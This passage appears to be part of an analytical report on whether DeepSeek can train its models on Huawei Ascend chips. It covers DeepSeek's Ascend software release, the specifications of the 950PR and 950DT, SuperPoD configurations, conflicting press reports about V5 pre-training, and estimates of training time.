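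Pangu Ultra is a strong counterexample to the agency's claim. Huawei pre-trained it on Ascend with more computing than V4-Pro later needed, and its results were competitive when it came out. In Huawei's tests, it scored 80.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, and 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. The claim is easier to defend if "top" means the leading models of 2026. It is also easier to defend if it covers only developers that do not make chips, though iFlytek's Spark X1 is a possible exception.

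The Pangu papers appeared in April and May 2025, close to the time of DeepSeek's attempt, so Ascend chips could pre-train a large model by then. But Huawei had designed the chips, written their software and chosen its model's dimensions to suit them. DeepSeek had to adapt designs and code that it had tuned for Nvidia chips, even with help from the engineers Huawei reportedly sent.

At the 11.67% utilization the Shenzhen team started with, 2,048 910Cs would need about 200 days to repeat V3's pre-training, compared with about 70 days at the 34.22% it reached. A team in DeepSeek's position could therefore have found Ascend too slow to be practical, even though the same chips were fast enough with better software. V4-Pro is harder to run efficiently than V3, so DeepSeek might have started with higher utilization in 2025, but the software available to it was also a year older.

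These comparisons make inexperience and immature software a more likely cause of the R2 failure than a fixed limit of the chips. They are less informative about reliability, the other weakness the Financial Times's sources described. Pangu Ultra suggests that Huawei could keep a large cluster of older chips working for months. If DeepSeek was using early 910Cs, its hardware may have failed more often than Huawei's, and it may have had less practice at recovering from failures.

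## DeepSeek's Ascend software and the Ascend 950 chips

In 2025, DeepSeek had to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips to Ascend chips that had no FP8 arithmetic. By December 2026, it had published Ascend versions of its main programming tools and was using the 950DT, one of Huawei's first chips with FP8, to answer customers' requests.

### The September 30 release

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published six tools for Ascend, each the counterpart of one it had already published for Nvidia's chips, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (2026). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the release as part of a trade in which Huawei gets a leading AI developer to show that its chips work, and DeepSeek gets computing power that it can't buy elsewhere.

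| Tool | What it does | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang | Turns short, Python-like programs into kernels | Training and inference |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | Training and inference |
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to experts on other chips and returns the results | Training and inference |
| TileKernels | Routes tokens to experts, converts number formats and does other smaller operations | Training and inference |
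| FlashMLA | Calculates sparse attention | Inference; support for training on Ascend is unclear |
| DeepSelect | Picks out selected items from a large set of data | Probably both |

The division between training and inference is based partly on DeepSeek's descriptions of the Nvidia versions. DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* introduced FlashMLA as a kernel for decoding, which is an inference task. DeepEP had one set of kernels for training and reading prompts, where the amount of data moved per second matters most, and another for decoding, where short delays matter more. DeepSeek describes DeepSelect only briefly, but it is probably meant to select the most relevant earlier tokens, since V4's sparse attention has to do this in both training and inference.

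DeepSeek said that the tools had come close to the hardware's limits in several important tests, but its announcement gave no speeds. The meaning of that claim depends on whether memory or calculation was the limit. On Nvidia's H800, the original FlashMLA moved 3,000 gigabytes per second in tests limited by memory. In tests limited by calculation, it reached 580 TFLOPS, about 59% of the chip's theoretical 16-bit speed.

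TileLang had run on Ascend before. SourcePulse's *tilelang-ascend* describes a separate project that became public on September 29, 2025, the day DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp. The project's developers tested it mainly on the A2 and A3 systems, the generations before the 950. An example in Huawei's software repository, *deepseek v4 flash tilelang and inductorAF*, also uses TileLang to speed up V4-Flash on the A3.

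DeepSeek's *TileKernels* documentation lists an Ascend 950 as a requirement, so the new tools would not have helped a training run on the older 910B or 910C.

### One matrix multiplication, from TileLang to the chip

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* uses it to explain how TileLang works. For example, a model might have to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, A and B.

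The programmer first divides the result into tiles of, for example, 128 by 128 numbers. That makes 1,024 tiles, which different parts of the chip can calculate at the same time. Each tile needs 128 rows of A and 128 columns of B. These strips are too big for the small, fast memory beside the multiplication circuits, so the chip loads them in pieces, multiplies each pair of pieces and adds the product to a running total. If each piece covers 64 of the 4,096 positions along the strip, the tile is complete after 64 rounds.

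The TileLang program specifies the tile size, the memory that holds each piece and how far loading should run ahead of calculation. If loading a pair of pieces and multiplying them each take one microsecond, a tile that needs 64 pairs takes 128 microseconds when the steps alternate. Loading the next pair during each multiplication cuts that to 65. The programmer requests this overlap in one line, and the compiler works out the individual transfers and the signals that keep them in order. According to 雷峰网, a matrix multiplication that takes over 500 lines in CUDA takes just over 30 in TileLang.

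TileLang began at Peking University and builds on Apache TVM, an open-source compiler. To produce a program for Ascend, it replaces general instructions with their equivalents in Ascend C, Huawei's language for writing kernels. It then rearranges the work to suit the particular chip's specifications. Finally, it writes two programs. One runs on the server's ordinary processor and schedules the job, and the other runs on the Ascend chip and does the calculation.

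Huawei's *Matmul使用说明*, a guide to Ascend C, shows how to write the same operation at this lower level. The kernel creates a matrix multiplication object, initializes it, sets A and B as inputs, runs the multiplication and closes the object. It can also add the same row of numbers, called a bias, to every row of the result. The chip's matrix cores, which Huawei calls Cube cores, do the multiplication, while its vector cores handle work such as applying a function to every number in the result.

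To make this work on Ascend, DeepSeek needed access to instructions below the level of Huawei's ready-made libraries. Cailian Press reports that Huawei opened both the Ascend C programming interface and the lower-level instruction system to support TileLang. DeepSeek can now write its own kernels when it invents a new kind of layer, instead of relying on Huawei to supply finished ones.

TileLang still depends on Huawei's software. TileKernels, for instance, needs CANN 9.2.0 or later, so a fault in CANN could affect a kernel that DeepSeek had written correctly.

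### Support for the backward pass

A kernel that works for inference covers only the forward pass. For a layer that multiplies its input X by its weights W to produce Y, training also needs two gradients:

gradient for X = (gradient for Y) × Wᵀ

gradient for W = Xᵀ × (gradient for Y)

The small T means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Both gradients are matrix multiplications, so a library such as DeepGEMM can calculate them if it supports the necessary shapes and number formats. The backward pass of attention is harder because it needs a separate kernel that retraces which tokens attended to which.

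DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a high-performance version on Ascend. It also says that TileLang implements most of the kernels used to train the V4 models, according to 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. These statements imply that DeepSeek has many of the backward kernels it needs. But DeepSeek wrote the remaining kernels in another way, and the announcement does not identify them.

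The public documentation is less complete than the announcement. In the TileKernels feature list, DeepSeek mentions a backward pass only for Engram, a component that lets a model look up stored information. It also lists kernels for routing tokens, converting to FP8 and linking V4's layers, but doesn't specify whether they cover the backward pass. DeepSeek says it has used all of the TileKernels in its own training and inference, but doesn't distinguish between use on Nvidia and Ascend chips.

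The sparse attention kernel matters most. When the Shenzhen team post-trained V4-Pro on 910Cs, the backward pass of sparse attention took 17% of all computing time. DeepSeek's announcement describes the Ascend version of FlashMLA as a way to process long texts more efficiently and doesn't mention the backward pass. If DeepSeek has a fast backward kernel for the 950, it could be in TileLang or in unpublished code.

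The release should make mistakes easier to find. TileKernels uses the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend and automatically selects the right version. It also includes tests and plain PyTorch versions of the operations for comparison. An engineer can therefore give both chips the same input and check each kernel separately. These tests are less useful for catching the tiny errors that build up over a long run.

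### DeepInfer

DeepSeek's strongest public evidence about the 950 comes from its inference software. On October 20, 2026, it published DeepInfer, the software behind its own model services (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*). The software supported both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On December 1, DeepSeek also published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend.

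DeepSeek says this system already handles large amounts of customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarizes figures DeepSeek published from two hours of operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half received the first token of their answer within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

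The wait is short largely because of caching, which reuses work on text the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. TechNode reports that most of the input tokens used it. If V4.1 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, like V4-Flash, the main calculations for 98,000 new tokens would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. A single chip running at a full 1,000 TFLOPS would need 2.5 seconds, nine times the reported wait.

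DeepSeek also calculated that each Ascend chip brought in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Chu (2026) in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. In October, DeepSeek had given a figure of $38 an hour per GPU, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). The Ascend figure is 46% of that, but the two come from different months and perhaps from different mixes of requests, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the chips' relative output.

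The ratio is plausible for inference, though. DeepInfer supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the October figure probably came from one of those. Epoch AI lists 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the B300, a Blackwell chip, and 4 for the 950DT, but the B300's theoretical four-bit computing speed is almost seven times the 950DT's. If the 950DT earns nearly half as much, its memory is probably the reason, and it would compare much worse in training.

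DeepSeek calls the Ascend service one of the best in the world for delay and cost in a statement reported by TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). DeepSeek does not give the number of Ascend chips in use or their share of its traffic in the statement. The published code covers less than a full commercial service. Chu reports that it supports V4.1 Flash and "offline" inference, or processing a prepared batch of requests.

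DeepInfer could still help with training indirectly by generating sample answers for reinforcement learning, though updating the model from those answers is a separate job.

### The 950PR and 950DT

Huawei's two 2026 chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, use the same computing silicon with different memory. In September 2025, Xu presented the 950PR for reading prompts and making recommendations, and the 950DT for generating answers and training models. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory because reading a prompt takes a lot of calculation for each byte fetched, while the 950DT has faster memory because generation and training fetch more data.

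Huawei has since published more detailed figures for several grades of both chips. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on computing hardware, has collected them. The table combines them with figures from Huawei's product pages for its Atlas 950 SuperPoD and its smaller Atlas 650E server. The 910C's memory bandwidth comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. All the figures are specifications rather than test results.

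| Chip | Matrix cores | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | FP8 speed (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | not compared | 758 to 800 | none | 128 | 3.2 | about 0.8 |
| 950PR, higher grade | 32 | 486 | 919 | 128 | 1.6 | up to 2 |
| 950PR, lower grade | 28 | 425 | 804 | 112 | 1.4 | up to 2 |
| 950DT, highest grade | 36 | 547 | 1,034 | 144 | 4.0 | up to 2 |
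| 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 32 (implied) | 486 | 919 | 96 | 4.0 | 1.68 |
| 950DT in the Atlas 650E | 28 (implied) | 425 | 804 | 96 | 4.0 | 1.68 |

The last two rows are each system's total divided by its number of chips. The results match the 32-core and 28-core grades almost exactly, so neither product contains the 36-core chip. Their chips have a third less memory than the 144 gigabytes Xu announced. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's production, which could explain the smaller amount.

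Surprisingly, the table shows that 16-bit speed has fallen by about a third since the 910C. Huawei made the new chip's two computing dies smaller, about 400 square millimetres each instead of 665, according to Epoch AI. Huawei gave up some speed per chip to get more usable chips from each wafer, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a manufacturing defect.

FP8 makes up for the loss, since a 32-core 950DT is 15% to 21% faster in FP8 than a 910C is in 16-bit arithmetic. The 950DT can also run DeepSeek's existing training method without a change of number format, because it supports MXFP8, in which a block of FP8 numbers shares a power-of-two scaling factor. DeepSeek adopted this kind of scaling factor with V3.1. For DeepSeek, the 950DT therefore improves on the 910C more in its suitability for training than in its speed.

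Xu's own forecast points the same way. He said that a SuperPoD of 8,192 950DTs would train models 17 times as fast as the earlier SuperPoD of 384 910Cs. But it would have more than 21 times as many chips:

speed per chip, relative to the 910C = 17 ÷ (8,192 ÷ 384) ≈ 0.8

Huawei therefore expected each 950DT to do about a fifth less training work than a 910C. Some of that loss may occur because more chips are harder to keep busy. Xu also gave an absolute speed of 4.91 million tokens per second but did not name the model, so the figure cannot be compared with V3's training.

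The Shenzhen project's 910Cs each delivered about 259 to 274 TFLOPS of useful work. A 32-core 950DT would need to reach 28% to 30% of its FP8 peak to match them. DeepSeek's V3 run reached just under 20% of the H800's FP8 peak, but the 950DT should be easier to keep busy because it has far more link capacity relative to its computing speed. It can perform about 550 operations in the time its links take to move one byte, compared with almost 5,000 for the H800.

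Memory could be a tighter constraint. The Shenzhen team used 104 to 110 gigabytes on each 910C, more than the 96 gigabytes on the 950DTs in Huawei's current products. FP8 would shrink some of that data, but moving the same job to the 950DT would probably still require spreading the model over more chips.

The 950DT has begun to ship. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works, included one in its *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, published in June 2026. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* describes that chip as an early sample, two months before the 950DT was due on Huawei Cloud. According to Chu, by December DeepSeek had identified the machines serving V4.1 Flash as "Ascend 950DT-PC16 UBL128" in its published figures. DeepSeek therefore has working 950DT systems, but using them to serve customers doesn't show whether it has enough to pre-train a large model.

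### What SemiAnalysis measured

Shan and Patel tested a 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, a combination that falls between the two grades in Huawei's white paper. They found many other variants of the 950PR and 950DT, with different core counts and amounts of memory and cache. Some may be virtual or exist only for testing.

They attribute the variety to manufacturing. Only some of the computing dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so Huawei grades both and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. They write that Nvidia grades only the computing dies. Grading both lets Huawei sell more of what it makes, but the product is less uniform.

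One of their tests measured how long the chip waits for data. The test program reads a number from memory, uses it as the address of the next number, and so on, so the chip cannot start a read until the previous one has finished. Each read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the program running, 182 with 56 copies, and 391 with 64. The chip has 56 vector cores, so the last eight copies apparently had to wait for a second round.

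Shan and Patel ran the same kind of test separately on each core and found two groups of cores with distinct timing patterns, which match the chip's two dies. They also worked out which cores share resources by running different jobs side by side and looking for slowdowns. Engineers can use such details to decide where a kernel should place its data.

These measurements confirm how the chip works, but they come from a 950PR. Huawei intends the 950DT, which has memory two and a half times as fast, for training. The article then describes DeepSeek's new software and how V4.1 Flash runs, which is again inference rather than training.

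The second round in the memory test shows how chip variants can complicate training. A multiplication whose result is 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has 64 tiles of the size used earlier. A chip with 32 matrix cores finishes them in two rounds, while one with 28 cores needs three. The second chip has an eighth fewer cores but takes 50% longer. Engineers can choose a different tile size for it, but they must then tune and test kernels for each variant. In a training cluster with both variants, the faster chips would sit idle for part of every step. DeepSeek can avoid this by training on a single variant, if Huawei can supply enough of it.

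### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, SuperPoD Flex and UBL128

In September 2025, Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a group of up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. It would have 160 cabinets, 128 for computing and 32 for communication, and occupy 1,000 square metres. Optical cables would connect the cabinets, and the chips would have a total of 1,152 terabytes of memory. Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026.

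The product Huawei has presented is smaller. In July 2026, *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) described the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as a system of 1,024 chips. Huawei's product page also lists 1,024 chips as the maximum, and 64 chips for a smaller version that fills one cabinet. At 96 gigabytes per chip, the 1,024-chip version has about 98 terabytes of memory. Huawei may still deliver the 8,192-chip version, but its published product specifications don't describe it.

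DeepSeek uses a third layout. Cailian Press reports that Huawei contributed two designs it had defined with DeepSeek, SuperPoD Flex and a network arrangement called UBL128. "UB" presumably stands for UnifiedBus, Huawei's system for linking chips. DeepSeek's announcement refers to a jointly developed SuperPoD of 128 Ascend 950s, and UBL128 is evidently the network for that system. Neither company has published a full description of how SuperPoD Flex differs from Huawei's other SuperPoDs.

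The Atlas 650E is an example of how smaller groups can be connected. Each 950 has 18 ports, and each port can carry 112 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. In a pair of these servers, each of the 16 chips connects directly to the other 15, which gives 15 × 112 = 1,680 gigabytes per second, the same speed Huawei lists. The "PC16" in the name of DeepSeek's machines may refer to a similar group of 16. A chip with 18 ports can't connect directly to 127 others, so a group of 128 needs switches, or some chips have to pass on data for others.

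A group of 128 chips joined by fast links suits DeepSeek's models well. V3's training spread each layer's experts across 64 chips, and many tokens had to cross the slower network between servers to reach their experts. With UBL128, those 64 chips could exchange tokens over fast links.

A group of this size is still too small on its own for the largest models. At 12 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro's weights, gradients and optimizer data take up about 19 terabytes, but 128 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each have about 12 terabytes in total. DeepSeek would have to spread the data over at least two groups or keep some of it in the servers' main memory. V4-Flash, at 3.4 terabytes, would fit easily.

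### The three weaknesses reported in 2025

The Financial Times's sources had complained of inferior software, slow links between chips and poor stability. Of these, software has improved the most. DeepSeek no longer has to wait for Huawei to write every new kernel, and its engineers can test the same operation on Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", while Epoch AI judges it far less mature than Nvidia's. They may both be right about different users, because DeepSeek had Huawei's full support and spent months on its own models, whereas an ordinary customer starts with whatever Huawei and DeepSeek have published.

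DeepEP carries tokens to experts and back, but the released tools don't add up gradients across chips at the end of each step, which training also requires. A library called NCCL usually does this on Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's equivalent is HCCL. 雷峰网 points out that the two differ in their commands, speed with different amounts of data and handling of faults, and that a mistake in converting from one to the other could ruin a training run without a visible error. In the Shenzhen project, nearly half of communication time went to combining results between chips, which is mainly the kind of work HCCL does.

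Link speed inside a group now looks like a strength. Even at the 1.68 terabytes per second in Huawei's current products, a 950DT's links are about twice as fast as the 910C's and four times as fast as the H800's. Traffic between groups is the harder problem. At 270 TFLOPS of useful work per chip, a model that needed as much pre-training as V4-Pro would take about 400 days on a single SuperPoD of 1,024 chips. Cutting that to about 50 days would take eight SuperPoDs, or 64 groups of 128 chips.

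Gradients would then have to cross an ordinary data-centre network. In the Atlas 650E, each chip's connection to that network carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second in each direction. The links inside the group carry about 17 times as much. The H800s that trained V3 also had connections of 50 gigabytes per second between servers, so this speed doesn't rule out a large training run. But neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has published a test of many 950DT groups training one model.

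Huawei has tried to improve stability mainly by making the links between chips more reliable. Xu said that the new SuperPoDs detect a fault in an optical path and switch to another within about 100 nanoseconds, fast enough not to affect the training software. He said that the optical links are 100 times more reliable than before. According to the product page, the system also resends lost data and keeps a link working when one of its lanes fails. A link with a failed lane presumably runs more slowly, which is much better than a crash but could still delay every other chip in a training run.

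These measures don't help when a chip itself fails or calculates a wrong value. Huawei has not published a failure rate for the 950, and the chip is too new to have a long record. Lessons about which 910Cs fail, and why, may not apply to the 950 because its manufacturing is different. Epoch AI notes that many of the 910C's computing dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese company TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

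DeepSeek's use of the 950DT to serve customers will gradually produce some of this information, since overheating and faulty memory also occur during inference. But the figures published so far cover only two hours, and a pre-training run would have to keep thousands of 950DTs working together for weeks.

No one has publicly tested FP8 training on Ascend at full scale either. The 950 could have a flaw like the H800's imprecise summing of FP8 products, a different flaw, or none. DeepSeek could check by training a small model on each chip with the same data and comparing the error scores, much as it did when it first compared FP8 with 16-bit arithmetic. It may well have done this already, but it has published no results.

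## The V5 plan and the reports that conflict with it

Between September and November 2026, three news outlets relying on unnamed sources gave conflicting accounts of what DeepSeek would do with Huawei's newest chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted 160,000 of them for inference. The Information reported that Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, wanted to train more on Chinese chips. STAR Market Daily then reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Ascend.

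### The order for Inner Mongolia

On September 4, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the chips were for answering users' requests and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) adds that DeepSeek had tried Huawei hardware for training before but still relied on Nvidia for that work. Neither company confirmed the order.

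Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT has roughly half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's H100, so on paper the order would equal about 80,000 H100s. The order would cost $3.2 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip. Other reported Chinese clusters were much smaller. Shenzhen had recently announced one with 10,000 Ascend chips, and according to Outlook Business, the delivery company Meituan said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

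The order of 160,000 chips would still not fill the site, which DeepSeek reportedly wants to expand to about a gigawatt. That much power would give each chip 6,250 watts, several times what an AI chip and its share of the cooling normally need. Bloomberg's sources therefore described the hardware for only part of the site, and Channel Insider points out that the rest is unknown.

Chinese coverage also described the order as mainly for inference. According to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), DeepSeek and Huawei would jointly define a SuperPoD and tune it for the delay, output and cost of inference on long texts. The 950DT can also train models, so the choice of chip would not prevent DeepSeek from using the order for training instead.

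### What Liang told investors

On September 21, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority. Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. The Information attributed this to two people.

The "training chips" were almost certainly 950DTs. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for that quarter, and its public roadmap put the next generation, the Ascend 960, a year later.

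A priority is a weaker commitment than a plan for a particular model. Liang was also speaking to investors, who would want to hear that the company had an answer to US export controls. But his reported remarks show that DeepSeek's leadership still wanted to train on Huawei chips after the failure with R2.

A purported transcript of a meeting with investors on May 20 contains more detail. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published it in July as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text and that Huxiu had not heard the recording. Speech recognition and AI software had produced the transcript without separating the speakers, so names and numbers could be wrong.

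According to Huxiu's summary, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably Nvidia's Hopper generation. The summary also mentions 16,000 Huawei Ascend 950s for adapting DeepSeek's software. It calls production capacity the only main bottleneck for Chinese chips and says their reputation for poor software could change within a year.

A description attached to the same page gives the 20,000 figure for all of China. That cannot be right, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The figure of 16,000 Ascend 950s is hard to interpret because in May Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR but probably not yet the 950DT. Either most of the 16,000 were 950PRs, or Huawei had not yet delivered all the chips it had promised.

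If The Information's sources were describing the May meeting, Liang had set the goal of training on Chinese chips more than three months before Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had no current plan to train on the 950DT. The articles' publication order would then be weak evidence of the order in which DeepSeek made its decisions.

### The November 3 report

The Eastmoney, 凤凰网 and TechNode articles on the V5 plan are copies of one report, so they add no independent support. Eastmoney credits Cailian Press, while 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek V5计划采用华为昇腾芯片进行预训练* (2026) credits STAR Market Daily for the same wording. TechNode also credits STAR Market Daily but links to Cailian Press's website.

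STAR Market Daily's article contains one sentence of new information. Its reporter had learned from several people in the "industry chain" that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Ascend chips. The rest is public background, including the early deployment at Gui'an, Huawei's support for V4, the September software release and the Shenzhen post-training project.

The Chinese text specifies pre-training, which TechNode's English summary shortens to "train". Post-training V5 on Ascend would be a much smaller change, since the Shenzhen team had already post-trained V4-Pro on it.

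"Industry chain" can cover chip suppliers, server makers, data-centre operators and software partners. People at these companies could easily know about orders, deliveries and technical preparations, but they would be less likely to know whether DeepSeek had made a final decision about its next flagship model or was keeping Nvidia chips in reserve. Some might also profit from the news. Chu reported that shares in two companies tied to Huawei's computing business rose by the daily limit on December 2 for the fifth session in a row. People with a stake in Ascend sales are less reliable sources than DeepSeek's engineers would be, though this doesn't show that the V5 sources were wrong.

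The article omits most of the details needed to judge the plan, including the Ascend model, the number of chips, the location, the start date, the size of V5, and whether Ascend chips would do all of the pre-training. It includes no comment from DeepSeek or Huawei.

It also does not mention the reported failure to train R2 on Ascend. Its statement that Ascend had "mainly" done inference for DeepSeek is accurate but incomplete. Readers who knew of the failure might have judged the plan differently.

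### The Ascend 950 and the 2027 date

According to *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), from the Chinese finance site Jinrongjie (金融界), DeepSeek planned to use the Ascend 950 as V5's core training hardware, and the project's schedule pointed to 2027. These two details often accompany the V5 story, but they come from a different report, which Jinrongjie credits to the news outlet Caiwen.

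| | STAR Market Daily | Caiwen, as summarized by Jinrongjie |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Several people in the industry | No sources described |
| Stage | Pre-training | Training |
| Chip | Ascend, no model given | Ascend 950 |
| Date | None | 2027 |
| Earlier use of Ascend | Mainly inference | Only inference for the previous version |

Jinrongjie's page carries a notice that AI generated the text from third-party data, so its exact wording deserves little weight. The page's claim about earlier use of Ascend chips also conflicts with Huawei's statement that V4-Flash was partly trained on them.

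Jinrongjie posted its summary at 11:37 on November 3, almost three hours before Eastmoney posted the STAR Market Daily article. Caiwen may have had its own sources, or both outlets may have heard the account from the same people. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, repeated both details the next day for the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes.

The details are plausible even though the sourcing is thin. The 950 suits DeepSeek's FP8 training method, and the 960 would come too late for most of 2027. But "core" hardware need not mean the only hardware, and the 2027 goal could mean starting a training run, finishing one or releasing the model.

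### How many 950DTs Huawei can make

Huawei could not fill the Inner Mongolia order quickly. Channel Insider reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, shortages of advanced memory could limit 950DT output in 2026 to the low hundreds of thousands of chips. Huawei also had to supply other Chinese customers and wanted to sell small quantities abroad. Delivering all of DeepSeek's chips could take more than a year, and DeepSeek had asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to speed up.

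Epoch AI reached a similar number by estimating the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Its median estimate is that Chinese-made memory could support about 240,000 950DTs in 2026 and smuggled memory another 80,000. DeepSeek's order would take half of that total.

The estimate for Chinese-made memory is based on 96 gigabytes per chip. The same supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips, the number DeepSeek ordered, if each had the 144 gigabytes Huawei originally announced. Huawei therefore has a strong reason to sell the 96-gigabyte version, even though training benefits from the extra memory.

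Most of Huawei's expected output in 2026 is chips other than the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.5 million Ascends, including 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs. Neither could simply replace missing 950DTs in training, because the 950PR's memory is much slower and the 910C doesn't support FP8.

The data centre would also open late for a 2027 training run. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* gives late 2027 or early 2028 as the start of partial operations at the site, in the city of Ulanqab. If Caiwen's date is right and refers to the training itself, DeepSeek would probably have to train V5 somewhere else.

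DeepSeek may already have data-centre space in Ulanqab. In April 2026 it advertised jobs there for people to deliver and run data centres, according to an article by Liu Xihe that Huxiu republished as *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). The city's data bureau listed DeepSeek among the companies with model-training projects there. Liu infers that DeepSeek had been using other companies' buildings before it decided to build its own. The plan for the new gigawatt also combines leased and self-built space, so some of the computing could start before DeepSeek finishes its own construction.

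The city's list does not name any chips. A US official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek's Nvidia Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, so the training projects could easily be running on those.

### How long a run of V4-Pro's size would take

A rough calculation shows whether the supply of 950DTs would rule out pre-training V5. It is an illustration, because V5's size is unknown and nobody has published a large training run on the 950DT. The calculation uses V4-Pro as a stand-in for V5:

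| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 49 billion | V4-Pro |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | V4-Pro |
| Operations per active parameter per token | 6 | Standard approximation |
| Peak FP8 speed per chip | 919 TFLOPS | Huawei's figure for a 950DT with 32 matrix cores |
| MFU | 30% of the FP8 peak | Assumption |
| Chips in one SuperPoD | 8,192 | The largest version Huawei has announced |

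The first three inputs give the amount of computing:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The other three give the useful speed of the SuperPoD:

8,192 × 919 × 10¹² × 0.30 ≈ 2.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Dividing the first result by the second gives about 4.3 million seconds, or 50 days. With Epoch AI's rounder figure of 1,000 TFLOPS per chip, the run would take 46 days.

An MFU of 30% is reasonable but somewhat optimistic. It would roughly match the Shenzhen project's useful speed per chip, but V3's run reached only about 20% of the FP8 peak. If FP8 training on the 950DT proved unstable, DeepSeek would have to use 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is only 486 TFLOPS.

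The size of the SuperPoD matters even more. The version Huawei currently lists has up to 1,024 chips, while the design it developed with DeepSeek has 128.

| Chips | 30% MFU in FP8 | 20% MFU in FP8 | 30% MFU in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 50 days | 75 days | 94 days |
| 1,024 | 398 days | 597 days | 752 days |
| 128 | 8.7 years | 13 years | 16 years |

One SuperPoD of the kind Huawei lists today could not finish the job within 2027, even if it started on January 1, so DeepSeek would have to connect several.

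These times assume no failures. Suppose again that each chip fails once in 1,000 days, that the cluster saves its work every 20 minutes and that a restart takes 20 minutes. A cluster of 8,192 chips would fail about eight times a day, and the 50-day run would take 59 days. If each chip failed every 50 days instead, the cluster would fail about every nine minutes, and the run would take more than a year.

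V5 will probably also be larger than V4-Pro, which needed almost three times as much computing as V3. Another threefold increase would turn 50 days into about 150. DeepSeek would need more time for smaller trial runs beforehand and post-training afterwards.

Even so, a cluster of 8,192 chips is only about 5% of the Inner Mongolia order and less than 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production in 2026. If Huawei delivered the 160,000 chips at a steady rate over 18 months, the first 8,192 would arrive within four weeks. Deliveries usually start slowly, so the wait might be longer, but a shortage that delays a much larger inference centre by a year would not necessarily delay a training cluster by as much.

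The cluster wouldn't need a gigawatt site either. Even at the earlier calculation's 6,250 watts per chip, which is far too high, 8,192 chips would need 51 megawatts. DeepSeek could rent that much capacity in an existing data centre.

### Ways to reconcile the reports

DeepSeek may have changed its plan. Bloomberg's sources said that it had no plans to train on the chips "currently", and STAR Market Daily published its report two months later. Between the two reports, DeepSeek released its Ascend tools, which cover much of the software needed for training. If engineers had recently shown that these tools worked, the company might have become confident enough to choose Ascend for V5.

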